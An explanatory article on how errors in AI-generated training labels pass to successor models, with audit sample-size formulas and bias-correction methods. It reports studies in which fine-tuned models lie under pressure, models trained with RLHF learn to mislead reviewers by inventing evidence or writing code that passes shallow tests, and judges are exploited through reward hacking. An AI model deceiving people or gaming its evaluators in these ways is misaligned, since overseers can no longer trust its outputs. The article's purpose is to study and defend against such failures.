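# Safeguards for honesty in AI-labeled training data

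## What are AI labels, and how do their errors reach the next model?

An AI label is an AI model's judgment, used as training data for a model. It may be a score for an answer, a preference between two answers, or a verdict on whether an answer is correct. The person or model that supplies the judgment is the labeler. People once supplied nearly all such judgments, but large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now supply many at a much lower cost. The model that learns from the labels is the successor, which can be a new model or the next version of the labeler. If the labeler has a fact wrong or tends to favor a certain style of answer, the successor can learn the same error or preference.

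### From a prompt to a successor

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. At that stage, as Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, explains, it may reply to a question with more questions, or make up plausible names. Developers correct this by training it further on good answers, but good answers are slow to write. Picking the best of several answers is much easier, and a pick is a label. The labeling pipeline usually runs like this:

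1. Developers collect prompts, meaning questions or tasks.
2. A model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
3. A judge, which is a language model with instructions to score or compare answers, reads the candidates and returns a label. Often it works from a rubric, a written list of criteria.
4. Developers use the labels to train the successor.

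The last step takes several forms. The simplest is to keep the best-rated answers, discard the rest and train on what remains. A more common method goes through a reward model, which learns from preference labels to predict a score for any answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard assumption that links the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

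P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and as the gap widens, the higher-scoring answer becomes nearly certain to be chosen. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the successor to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting model. Direct preference optimization raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one without using a reward model.

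In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward comes from a model's judgments. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two ways to do this: the AI labels can train a reward model, or the judge's scores can serve as the reward directly. The main alternative is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or a reference answer decides the reward, for example by whether a math answer matches the correct one. RLVR leaves much less room for opinion, but it only works on tasks where someone can supply that program or reference answer.

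A preference label records only which answer was chosen. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a person asked who the president of South Africa was and received two answers. One read "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, in full sentences, and advised checking recent sources. The label favors the second answer, which was correct. A reward model can fit this label equally well by rewarding the right name, the extra length or the cautious tone, and only other comparisons can distinguish among these. If the labeler tends to favor longer answers whether or not they are true, the reward model will learn to do the same.

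### How developers use AI labels now

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the name RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote roughly ten principles and had a model choose the better of two answers according to a principle. They mixed these harmlessness labels with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that model for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for harm. The team also tested models as judges on 438 comparisons, and the larger ones performed close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Neither test measured how often the trained assistant's statements were true. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues later found that RLAIF could match human feedback on tasks such as summarization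 and dialogue.

Recent technical reports describe a much larger role for AI labels. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has dropped the traditional reward model built on extensive human annotation. Instead, the model being trained also acts as the judge and scores attempts against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". DeepSeek describes the scoring as highly robust but reports no error rate. It trains more than ten specialist models in this way or a similar one, then trains a single student model to match the specialists' word probabilities on text that the student writes. A bad judgment in a specialist's training can therefore affect the final model, even though the final stage doesn't use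 the label itself.

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, describes AI labels in at least three formats. An AI judge passes or fails recorded attempts at tool-using tasks, and only the passing attempts go into the training data. A second judge, trained for the purpose, flags sentences that make factual claims without support in the context. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, the model ranks its own answers in pairs. To keep this self-judging reliable, the developers continually update the judge on tasks with verifiable answers, hoping that its judgment will also improve on tasks without them. Such a carryover is plausible, but gains on general benchmarks cannot show how much of it happened.

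In *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot extends AI judging to coding and search agents, which are also rewarded for verified outcomes. The judges' listed criteria include helpfulness, level of detail, visual quality and strict instruction following. They do not include truth, though the verified outcomes presumably cover some of it. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to limit reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better.

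When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to create synthetic training data, including "rankings of possible responses", and that this data can help train future versions of Claude. It did not say what share of the training this accounts for.

In the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 systems, the labeler and the successor are essentially the same network, a few training steps apart. This matters for factual errors because a network that has learned a wrong date can write that date and then approve it.

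*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes labels that extend the designers' own views to new cases from labels that serve as evidence, for instance about whether a statement is true. The paper discusses human labelers, but this distinction also applies to AI judges. Its third role, in which labelers have authority as representatives of the public, has little bearing on them. If a developer wants more detailed answers, a judge that rewards detail is labeling correctly. But when one overall score combines both kinds of label, a polished false answer can beat a plain true one even if the judge follows its instructions.

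### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness is how often a model's assertions are true. Honesty is whether the model asserts what it internally represents as true, and admits what it does not know. The two usually go together, but an honest model can be mistaken, and a dishonest one can happen to say something true.

Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but a model has learned from bad data that it opened in 1923. When a user asks for the date, the model answers 1923, which is false but honest. Another user asks and mentions a centenary party planned for 2032. Much of the model's training rewarded agreement, so it answers 1932. That answer is true, but it is dishonest because it contradicts what the model learned. A judge with the correct date would mark down the honest answer and reward the dishonest one, and the label would not show which answer was honest.

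There is evidence that the gap between accuracy and honesty exists in practice. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of more than 1,500 examples that first elicits what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the kinds of pressure, including requests for invented statistics and private instructions to give the user a false account of facts the model has been shown. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that most leading models of the time scored well on truthfulness tests but readily lied under pressure. So getting more answers right does not show that a successor model is honest.

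### Random and systematic error

Labels always contain mistakes. What matters for the successor is less how many there are than where they fall.

Imagine 1,000 prompts, each with one true and one false candidate answer and many comparisons between them. A careful labeler picks the true answer 90% of the time; in the other 10% the false one wins on clarity or some other merit. Now flip 5% of the labels at random. The true answer keeps its win in 95% of the cases where it had one, and gains a win in 5% of the cases where it had lost:

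0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

The preference for the truth falls from 90% to 86%, and in the reward formula above, the score gap between the true and false answers shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.8. These flips are random errors, meaning mistakes unrelated to the content of the answer. At any flip rate below one half, random errors weaken the preference but do not reverse it, and more labels make its direction easier to detect.

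If the same number of flips instead all fall on the 50 prompts where the false answer sounds especially confident, the error is systematic. It favors the same kind of wrong answer each time.

| Labels | Preference for the true answer, all 1,000 prompts | On the 50 prompts with a confident false answer | On the other 950 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful labeler | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% flipped at random | 86% | 86% | 86% |
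| Same 5%, all on the 50 prompts | 86% | 10% | 90% |

The overall figure is the same in both damaged sets, so a developer who looks only at that figure cannot tell them apart. But on the 50 prompts the score gap is now about −2.2, and a successor trained on these labels learns to prefer the false answer there. More labels from the same labeler strengthen that preference.

Unlike the example, real datasets often have only one comparison per prompt, so a reward model has to generalize from one prompt to others. It can learn the bad exception only if the affected answers share a recognizable feature, such as a topic or a tone. Answers affected by systematic error normally do share one, for example a confident tone, which is easy to recognize.

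Training can then make a small error large. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model may be accurate on average over the answers in its training data and still fail once developers optimize against it, because optimization favors answers whose scores are too high. Optimization also shifts the successor toward answers that were rare or absent among those the labeler judged. Suppose 2% of a model's answers to some question are confident falsehoods that the reward model scores above everything else. A random answer has a 2% chance of being a falsehood, but if the developer draws 100 answers and keeps the top-scoring one, the chance is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces this effect but does not remove it.

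### Three levels of evidence, five protections

Studies of how to protect the next model measure quite different things, so it helps to sort them by the stage of the pipeline they cover.

Many studies show only that a safeguard reduces mistakes in AI labels, as measured against human-verified answers. This is useful but not enough, because an average over labels can hide the errors that the next model will learn, as the 86% in the table shows.

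Other studies train a successor model and show that it became more accurate on checkable tasks, such as math, programming or questions with a reference answer. This is stronger evidence, since any harm from optimization should show up in the result. But it doesn't cover questions outside the test, and it can't distinguish the honest 1923 from the dishonest 1932.

Honesty in the successor model is hardest to show where nobody can check its answers, because accuracy cannot be the measure there. Researchers can instead compare what a model asserts under pressure with what it asserts when it has no reason to mislead, as Ren and colleagues do. This comparison works without knowing the right answer, but the answer given without pressure is still only an output, and it imperfectly reflects what the model represents internally.

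Since random error largely averages out, a protection has to earn its cost mainly by catching systematic error, and for that it needs information that the labeler lacks. Developers and researchers have five main ways to bring such information in:

- In a human audit, people check a subset of the AI labels again, the audit sample, and use the disagreements to estimate or correct the labeler's mistakes.
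- A panel has several different AI judges label the same answers, in the hope that they do not all make the same mistakes.
- Rewards tied to checks replace or limit the judge's opinion with the result of running a program, matching a reference answer or comparing claims with documents.
- Provenance is a record or detectable trace of which model produced a piece of data or feedback, and it matters partly because a model's traits can pass to a successor even through data on unrelated subjects.
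- A gold set is a collection of items with human-verified answers that developers keep out of training and use to measure the labeler or the successor.

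## Can people catch bad labels by checking a sample?

AI usually produces far too many labels for people to check them all, so human auditors check a sample and infer from it what is wrong with the rest. How well this works depends partly on how rare errors can be and still do harm, and partly on whether people recognize an error when they see one.

### How few bad examples can do harm?

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how little bad data it takes to make a model less honest. They mixed various amounts of wrong medical advice into 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, then fine-tuned two small open models on the mixtures, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They scored the models on part of MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure.

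Adding about 100 pieces of bad advice, or 1% of the training examples, cut the Qwen model's honesty score by 25% compared with the original model and by more than 30% compared with a model trained only on the clean examples. Scores on standard math and programming tests hardly changed in mixtures with 5% to 20% bad advice, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the drop in honesty.

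Llama's results are harder to interpret. Clean fine-tuning raised its honesty score from 47.8 to 62.8, but with 1% bad advice in the data, the score reached only 50.4. The paper's text reports an 8% decline from the untouched model at this point, which does not match its table. The clean fine-tuned model is the better comparison, since the developer will fine-tune either way and wants to know whether the bad examples matter. On that comparison, 1% bad advice lowered the score by about 12 points. The score fell below the untouched model's at 2% bad advice and reached the mid-30s at 20% to 30%.

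The team also tested for deception by looking for answers that contradict the model's own written reasoning, but the results are weaker evidence than the honesty scores. Llama's deception rate clearly rose only at about 30% bad advice, from 25.7% to 30.6%, and it was back to 26.7% at 50%. Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8% with only 2% bad advice, but that is a difference of seven answers on a 180-question test, and it disappeared when the team used a different set of ordinary examples.

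In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four larger open models on similar mixtures. With 1% bad medical advice, the dishonesty rate was still about 30 percentage points higher than the original model's for Qwen3-235B, and about 24 points higher for Seed-OSS-36B. Reducing the bad share from 50% to 1% lowered the rates only modestly. These figures use models without the added fine-tuning as the baseline, so some of the rise could come from fine-tuning itself. The work also comes from the same Shanghai laboratory as the 2025 experiments, so it is not an independent replication.

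Subtle errors seem to do about as much harm as blatant ones. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on medical advice alone, it scored 74.5 for honesty after correct advice, 32.1 after subtly wrong advice and 32.5 after severely wrong advice. This is a problem for audits, because reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors. On the part of the benchmark that pressured models to write disinformation, however, the models trained on wrong advice scored higher than the one trained on correct advice.

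All of these experiments used bad demonstrations rather than bad preference labels, so the model practiced giving the wrong advice itself. A preference label usually reaches the successor through a reward model that has also learned from many other labels. The experiments therefore don't show that 1% bad preference labels would make a successor dishonest, but they do show that a developer should not assume 1% is harmless. This is especially true where a judge decides which answers go into the training data, because a bad answer that the judge passes becomes a bad demonstration.

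Hu and colleagues came closer to testing bad labels in an experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o-mini played people talking to an AI therapist and rated their satisfaction with the replies, so the ratings were AI labels. Some of these users were biased and tended to reward replies that supported their own leanings. The team fine-tuned Llama on the 10,000 best-rated of roughly 20,000 conversations. Its deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% when 10% of users were biased, 28.8% at 20%, and 36.5% when all were. The increase was small at 10% and smaller still at 20%. The biased users also changed the conversations, so the ratings may not account for the whole effect.

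### How many labels do people need to check?

Suppose that a share p of the labels is bad, and that a reviewer who looks at a bad label recognizes it with probability s. A randomly chosen check then exposes a bad label with probability ps, and the chance that n checks expose nothing is

P(nothing found) = (1 − ps)^n

For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad label, this has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

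| Share of bad labels (p) | Checks if the reviewer catches every error | Checks if the reviewer catches half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 checks work as well for ten million labels as for a hundred thousand, as long as the sample is random and small relative to the whole. At three minutes each, they take about 15 hours, which is manageable for almost any developer. At a defect rate of 0.01%, a perfect reviewer needs about 1,500 hours. The experiments above didn't include mixtures below 1%, so it is unclear whether defects this rare matter.

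A developer can also use the formula to interpret a clean audit. If a reviewer who catches every error finds none in 299 checks, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the labels are bad. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the same result gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 2% are bad.

Finding one bad label is much easier than learning how many there are, and removing them all is harder still. Take a dataset of 100,000 labels, of which 1,000 are bad:

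- To detect the problem, a perfect reviewer needs 299 checks.
- To estimate its size takes many more. On average those 299 checks turn up three bad labels, and three finds are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Pinning the rate down to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 checks.
- To find every bad label, the perfect reviewer has to check all 100,000. A reviewer who catches half of the errors would check all 100,000 and still leave 500 bad labels in the data.

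The value of a small audit therefore depends on what the developer does next. If the developer finds one bad label and looks for the cause, such as a judge that always rates a certain kind of answer higher, 299 checks can lead to thousands of corrected labels. If the developer just deletes the three bad labels and trains on the rest, the audit has achieved almost nothing. A middle option is to use the audited labels to correct the others statistically.

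### Choosing which labels to check

Random checks waste effort if the bad labels sit in one place and the auditor knows where to look. Suppose all the bad labels in a dataset with p = 1% concern medical questions, which make up 5% of the data. Among the medical labels the defect rate is then 20%, and a perfect reviewer needs only 14 checks there for a 95% chance of finding one. This is the appeal of stratified auditing, in which the auditor divides the labels into groups (strata), samples at random within each group, and weights the results by group size:

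estimated accuracy = Σ (group's share of the data × accuracy among its checked items)

The groups can be based on topic or on how confident a model was. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark by how confident the model said it was in each one. They already had the correct answers, so they could simulate checking only a few, estimate a model's accuracy from those, and compare the estimate with the truth. They repeated this 5,000 times for each audit size. Most models were overconfident, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because confidence only determines which group an answer goes into.

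OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. When an auditor estimated that accuracy from 200 checks, split equally among the groups, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points. Splitting the checks in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points. An equal split is a poor baseline here because the model was highly confident about most answers, which left the other groups small but with just as many checks. By the standard formula, 200 simple random checks would have an error of about 2.8 points. Proportional checking could match that error with roughly a fifth fewer checks. These figures describe how well an auditor can estimate accuracy on questions with known answers, and no one trained a successor model to test the effect on it.

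An auditor who checks only the labels that the judge was unsure about will miss its confident mistakes, which a successor model is most likely to learn as a consistent pattern. The weighting described above cannot correct for this, because the sample contains no confident labels to weight.

Another idea is to let a second model do most of the checking and use people only to measure how often it errs. Let q be the share of answers that the second model accepts, a its acceptance rate for correct answers and b its acceptance rate for wrong ones. The true accuracy is (q − b) / (a − b). People have to estimate a and b, and if the two are close together, small errors in those estimates cause large errors in the calculated accuracy.

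Choi and colleagues tested whether using a second AI model as a checker reduces the number of human labels an audit needs. Across 56 pairs of answering and checking models, it took fewer human labels than direct random checks in only 6 pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. Even these results assume unlimited AI judgments and leave out the human work of finding enough right and wrong answers for calibration. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as random checks. This is because 84% is only slightly better than the 80.5% a checker would score by approving every answer, which would give the auditor no information. The best pair, GPT-5.5 checking the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, needed about 30% fewer human labels. A second model therefore seems to help most when it is far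 stronger than the first, but a developer auditing its newest judge rarely has a far stronger model to use.

### Letting early results guide later checks

Auditors usually adjust what they check as they learn. If the first fifty checks suggest that medical labels are bad and programming labels are fine, it makes sense to devote more of the remaining checks to medicine. This is called adaptive auditing, and it can bias the result unless the auditor is careful.

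Choi and colleagues use a simple version with two stages. They begin with ten checks in each group, then give more of the remaining checks to groups that are large and have mixed results. Because the early results determine how many later checks each group gets, averaging all the checks in a group can bias the estimate. To avoid this, they count the early checks as they are and use only the later ones to estimate the accuracy of the labels that the first stage did not cover.

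An auditor who recomputes a confidence interval after every batch, and stops when the result looks good, is more likely to be misled. A standard 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the auditor computes it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value rises to about 14%, and it continues to rise with more checks.

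Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, deal with both problems at once. As each label arrives, their method works as follows:

1. It sets the probability of a human check from the judges' outputs and all earlier results, but never below a fixed minimum. A random draw then decides whether the check takes place.
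2. If a person does check the label, the result counts in inverse proportion to that probability. A label with a 10% chance of a check counts ten times, since it stands in for nine similar labels that people did not see.
3. For each possible value of the true rate, the method keeps a running bet that this value is wrong. The bet starts with a stake of 1. If the value is in fact right, the bet is fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.
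4. The method strikes out a value when the bet against it reaches 20. The remaining values form the interval.

The word "ever" in step 3 means that the auditor can check the interval after every label and stop at any point without losing the 95% guarantee.

The guarantee also holds regardless of how good the AI judges are. In simulations, Gao and colleagues gave three judges a common bias, then highly correlated errors, then a shared failure on about 8% of items. The intervals still contained the true value at least 95% of the time, because the random checks reached every kind of item. Better judges only reduce the number of checks needed.

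In the simulations, a popular shortcut, sending people the items on which the judges were unsure, did no better than choosing items at random. Sending them the items on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse. The choice should depend on how hard the human label is to predict, and the judges' uncertainty was a poor guide to that. A rule that learned to predict this difficulty from earlier checks needed about 10% fewer human labels than random choice. In one test on real data, the team estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people's preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. The agreement rate was about 62%, and the method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method.

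This saving is useful, but these figures measure agreement with preferences, not whether the preferred answers were true. An interval ten points wide can show that a judge is mediocre, but not that fewer than 1% of its labels are bad.

The minimum probability in step 1 is probably the most valuable part for catching rare errors. Suppose a dataset contains 100 bad labels that every judge rates as safe, so each gets only the minimum chance of a check. With a minimum of 1%, the chance that a person sees at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With a minimum of 3%, it is 95%. A developer who wants protection against errors that all the judges share has to have people check some labels that every judge rates as safe.

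### Do reviewers recognize the errors?

Human labels for difficult material contain many mistakes, but Gao and colleagues assume they contain none, as do Choi and colleagues in their main analysis. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often reviewers approved wrong outputs before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward modeled on human judgments.

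The researchers used two tasks with reliable answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. The researchers paid reviewers more for correct judgments. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one specific to the task and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how reviewers check code.

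RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but reviewers approved far more of their wrong outputs. The last two columns below apply the audit formula to these results, with p = 1% and a 95% chance of detection.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF | Checks needed before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 507 | 857 |
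| Story questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 561 | 1,004 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 425 | 574 |

On the story questions, the models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. On the programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests reviewers tend to run.

Later work has cast serious doubt on why this happened. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) reports another team's finding that the study's training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o produced this estimate by comparing the full and shortened stories. The reward models were not given the story and scored only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. The model therefore had little chance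 of learning to answer correctly, and a reward model that could not check the facts could still reward a good-sounding argument. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

The second team then repaired one setting, the story questions with the general reward model, and trained again. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. The repairs restored the full stories, but they also included a newer model, Llama 3.1, and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. When the team kept those two changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories clearly made a large difference. But even with the cut stories, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the prompt must have mattered too.

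The original study's lead researcher defended leaving out the story by pointing out that human judges in earlier work had not had the whole text either. Some real reviewing does work that way, but the original paper did not mention the restriction and presented its setup as standard practice.

With the second team's repairs, these experiments no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading by default. But the second team did not repeat the human study, and its repairs do not change what the original reviewers did. Even before RLHF, reviewers who had the story in front of them and money at stake approved 41% to 47% of wrong answers. They approved an even larger share from models whose training had rewarded persuasion without access to the facts.

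AI labeling can easily recreate that last condition. A judge that scores an answer about an obscure event without consulting any documents may have no more information about the event than the model that wrote the answer. The flawed experiment may represent this case reasonably well, though it is a poor guide to careful RLHF.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a smaller and more recent study, suggests how reviewers go wrong. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues such as fluency and structure, and let well-formed wrong answers pass. They also confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. One chatbot described the outcomes of a summit that had never taken place, citing credible references on related topics. A reviewer who only checks that the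 references exist would approve this answer. The study had only three evaluators, and its tasks and forms changed in every round, so it can illustrate the problem but not measure it.

If reviewers miss errors at random, the auditor can compensate by having more labels checked. This is usually a better use of time than having a second reviewer check the same labels. Two reviewers who each independently catch half of the errors will together catch 75%, so they need to check 398 labels to detect a 1% defect rate. Because both read every label, that takes 796 readings, while a single reviewer needs 598. A second reviewer helps even less if the same plausible errors fool both.

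Reviewers also reject good labels, and when bad labels are rare this can ruin an estimate. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for it, and the same reasoning applies to AI labels. If reviewers wrongly reject a share f of the good labels, the share they reject overall is

r = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose 1% of labels are bad (p), and reviewers reject 50% of the bad labels (s) and 2% of the good ones (f). They then reject about 2.5% of all labels (r), and four out of five rejections are mistakes. The auditor can recover the true rate of bad labels as p = (r − f) / (s − f), but only with good estimates of s and f. One way to get them is to mix in labels that experts have already judged and count how many of the good and bad ones reviewers reject. Without such a test, or repeated reviews of the same labels, the auditor generally cannot work out the true rate, however many labels people check.

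Using a single value of s also obscures the most serious problem, which is that some errors are much easier to spot than others. Suppose half of 1,000 bad labels approve obviously wrong answers, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and the other half approve convincing falsehoods, which they catch 10% of the time. On average, reviewers catch half. If they check the entire dataset and remove what they catch, 50 obvious errors and 450 convincing ones remain. The review halves the number of bad labels, but 90% of those left approve convincing falsehoods, which gives the successor a largely systematic error to learn.

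A larger sample hardly helps with errors that reviewers almost never recognize. If reviewers recognize 5% of the bad labels they check, detecting a 1% defect rate takes 5,990 checks, and if they recognize none, no number is enough. More time, better tools or reviewers who know the subject can raise the recognition rate, but only if the text contains something to recognize. Some signals that affect a successor model are invisible to any reader. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

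## Can a few human labels correct many AI labels?

Adding the human labels from an audit to the training set changes very little, because they cover only a small part of the data. Suppose an AI judge has rated 92% of 100,000 answers as truthful, and people recheck 500 of them at random and find that only 86% are. Replacing the judge's labels for those 500 answers with the human ones lowers the share of all answers labeled truthful from 92% to 91.97%. Even if people relabeled 20% of the data, 4.8 of the 6 percentage points of bias would remain.

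Training on a mixture has the same problem. In the earlier example with 50 prompts where a false answer sounds confident, the bad labels favored the true answer only 10% of the time, while a careful labeler favored it 90% of the time. If careful human labels make up 20% of the comparisons on those prompts, the combined labels favor the true answer 26% of the time, so the successor still learns to prefer the false one. People would have to label more than half of the comparisons to reverse this.

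### Subtracting the bias

The 500 checked answers are more useful as a measurement of the judge's bias. They have both an AI label and a human label, so the developer can calculate how far the judge is off and subtract that from the overall average:

corrected estimate = AI average on all items − (AI average on checked items − human average on checked items)

If the judge also rated 92% of the checked answers as truthful, the corrected estimate is 92 − (92 − 86) = 86%.

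Statisticians now call this prediction-powered inference, though the idea goes back to survey sampling in the 1970s. It works because the checked items are a random sample, so the judge's bias on them is, on average, its bias on all the items. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The reviewers' mistakes do carry over into the estimate.

The AI labels help when the human-checked sample happens to differ slightly from the full set. In this example they don't change the estimate, because the plain average of the 500 human labels is also 86%. But suppose the judge had rated only 90% of the checked answers as truthful, against 92% overall. The sample would then probably contain more than its share of bad answers, and the corrected estimate would rise to 92 − (90 − 86) = 88%.

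*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the uncertainty as a sum of two parts. With N AI labels, n checked items, and p as the share that the judge approves,

variance = p(1 − p) / N + Var(AI label − human label) / n

where a label is 1 for "truthful" and 0 otherwise. With 100,000 AI labels, the first part alone gives a 95% margin of less than 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 human checks, and collecting more AI labels would barely reduce it.

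The second part depends on how the judge's mistakes are distributed. Here are two judges that both approve 92% of the 500 checked answers, when people approve 86%:

| Judge's mistakes on 500 items | Agreement with people | Margin from human labels alone | Margin with full correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves 30 false answers, rejects no true ones | 94% | ±3.0 points | ±2.1 points |
| Approves 55 false answers, rejects 25 true ones | 84% | ±3.0 points | ±3.5 points |

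Both judges have the same bias of 6 points, but the second one makes the estimate worse than if the developer had ignored it. The remedy is to give the AI labels less weight:

estimate = human average on checked items + λ × (AI average on all items − AI average on checked items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value for the second judge is about 0.25, which brings the margin back to roughly ±3.0 points, but the judge then contributes almost nothing.

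### How much human work can this save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels a judge can replace in this kind of estimate. If ρ is the correlation between the AI and human labels, the judge can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many AI labels the developer collects. For the first judge in the table this comes to about 2.1, so 500 checks are worth about 1,070. For the second it is 1.04.

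They then proved a limit for the case that matters most to a developer with a new model. If the judge's labels are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the correction can save at most half of the human labels. This limit applies to the second judge, which is right 84% of the time about a model that is right 86% of the time, and its actual saving is only about 4%. The limit rises as the judge improves, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels.

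Even a judge with a high agreement rate and no overall bias may not reduce the number of human labels needed. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves a random 95% of its answers agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time but saves no human labels.

Dorner and colleagues found that yes-or-no AI labels reduced the number of human labels needed by less than half in almost every case they tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The exceptions were leading models of the time judging the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no label helped somewhat. Similarly, Choi and colleagues found that a second model seldom reduced the human work in an audit.

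The limit assumes that people check a random sample and that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. When judging is much easier, a judge can be right more often than the model and save more human labels. The limit applies to estimating an average, which is a different task from correcting the individual labels that a successor learns from.

### Correcting the training itself

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model by minimizing a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model comes to favor the answer that the label prefers. Their debiased DPO uses

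debiased loss = average loss on AI-labeled pairs − average over human-labeled pairs of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The judge first labels the human-labeled pairs too, so each pair has both labels. When the two labels agree, the difference in the brackets is zero and the pair adds nothing to the correction. When they disagree, the formula subtracts the loss for the judge's choice and adds the loss for the person's choice.

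Unlike simple mixing, this keeps the large number of AI labels from drowning out the human ones. With 100,000 AI-labeled pairs and 500 human-labeled pairs, each disagreement has 200 times the weight of an AI label (1/500 versus 1/100,000, when w is 1). On the prompts with confident falsehoods, the judge's errors cancel out on average, and the successor is trained toward the careful labeler's 90% preference for the truth. But if such prompts make up 5% of the data, 500 random checks will include only about 25 of them, and a reviewer's mistake on one of those also has 200 times the weight of an AI label.

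The weight w is for cases where the human-labeled answers come from a different source. A developer might have old human comparisons of answers by an earlier model, and the judge's bias on those may differ from its bias on the new model's answers. The weight is therefore larger for pairs that the new generator is more likely to produce:

w = (probability of answer A from the new generator / probability from the old one) × (the same ratio for answer B)

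If each answer is twice as likely to come from the new generator, the pair counts four times. Xia and colleagues estimated the weights with a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart. On summarization, using the weights raised the successor's win rate by only about half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error.

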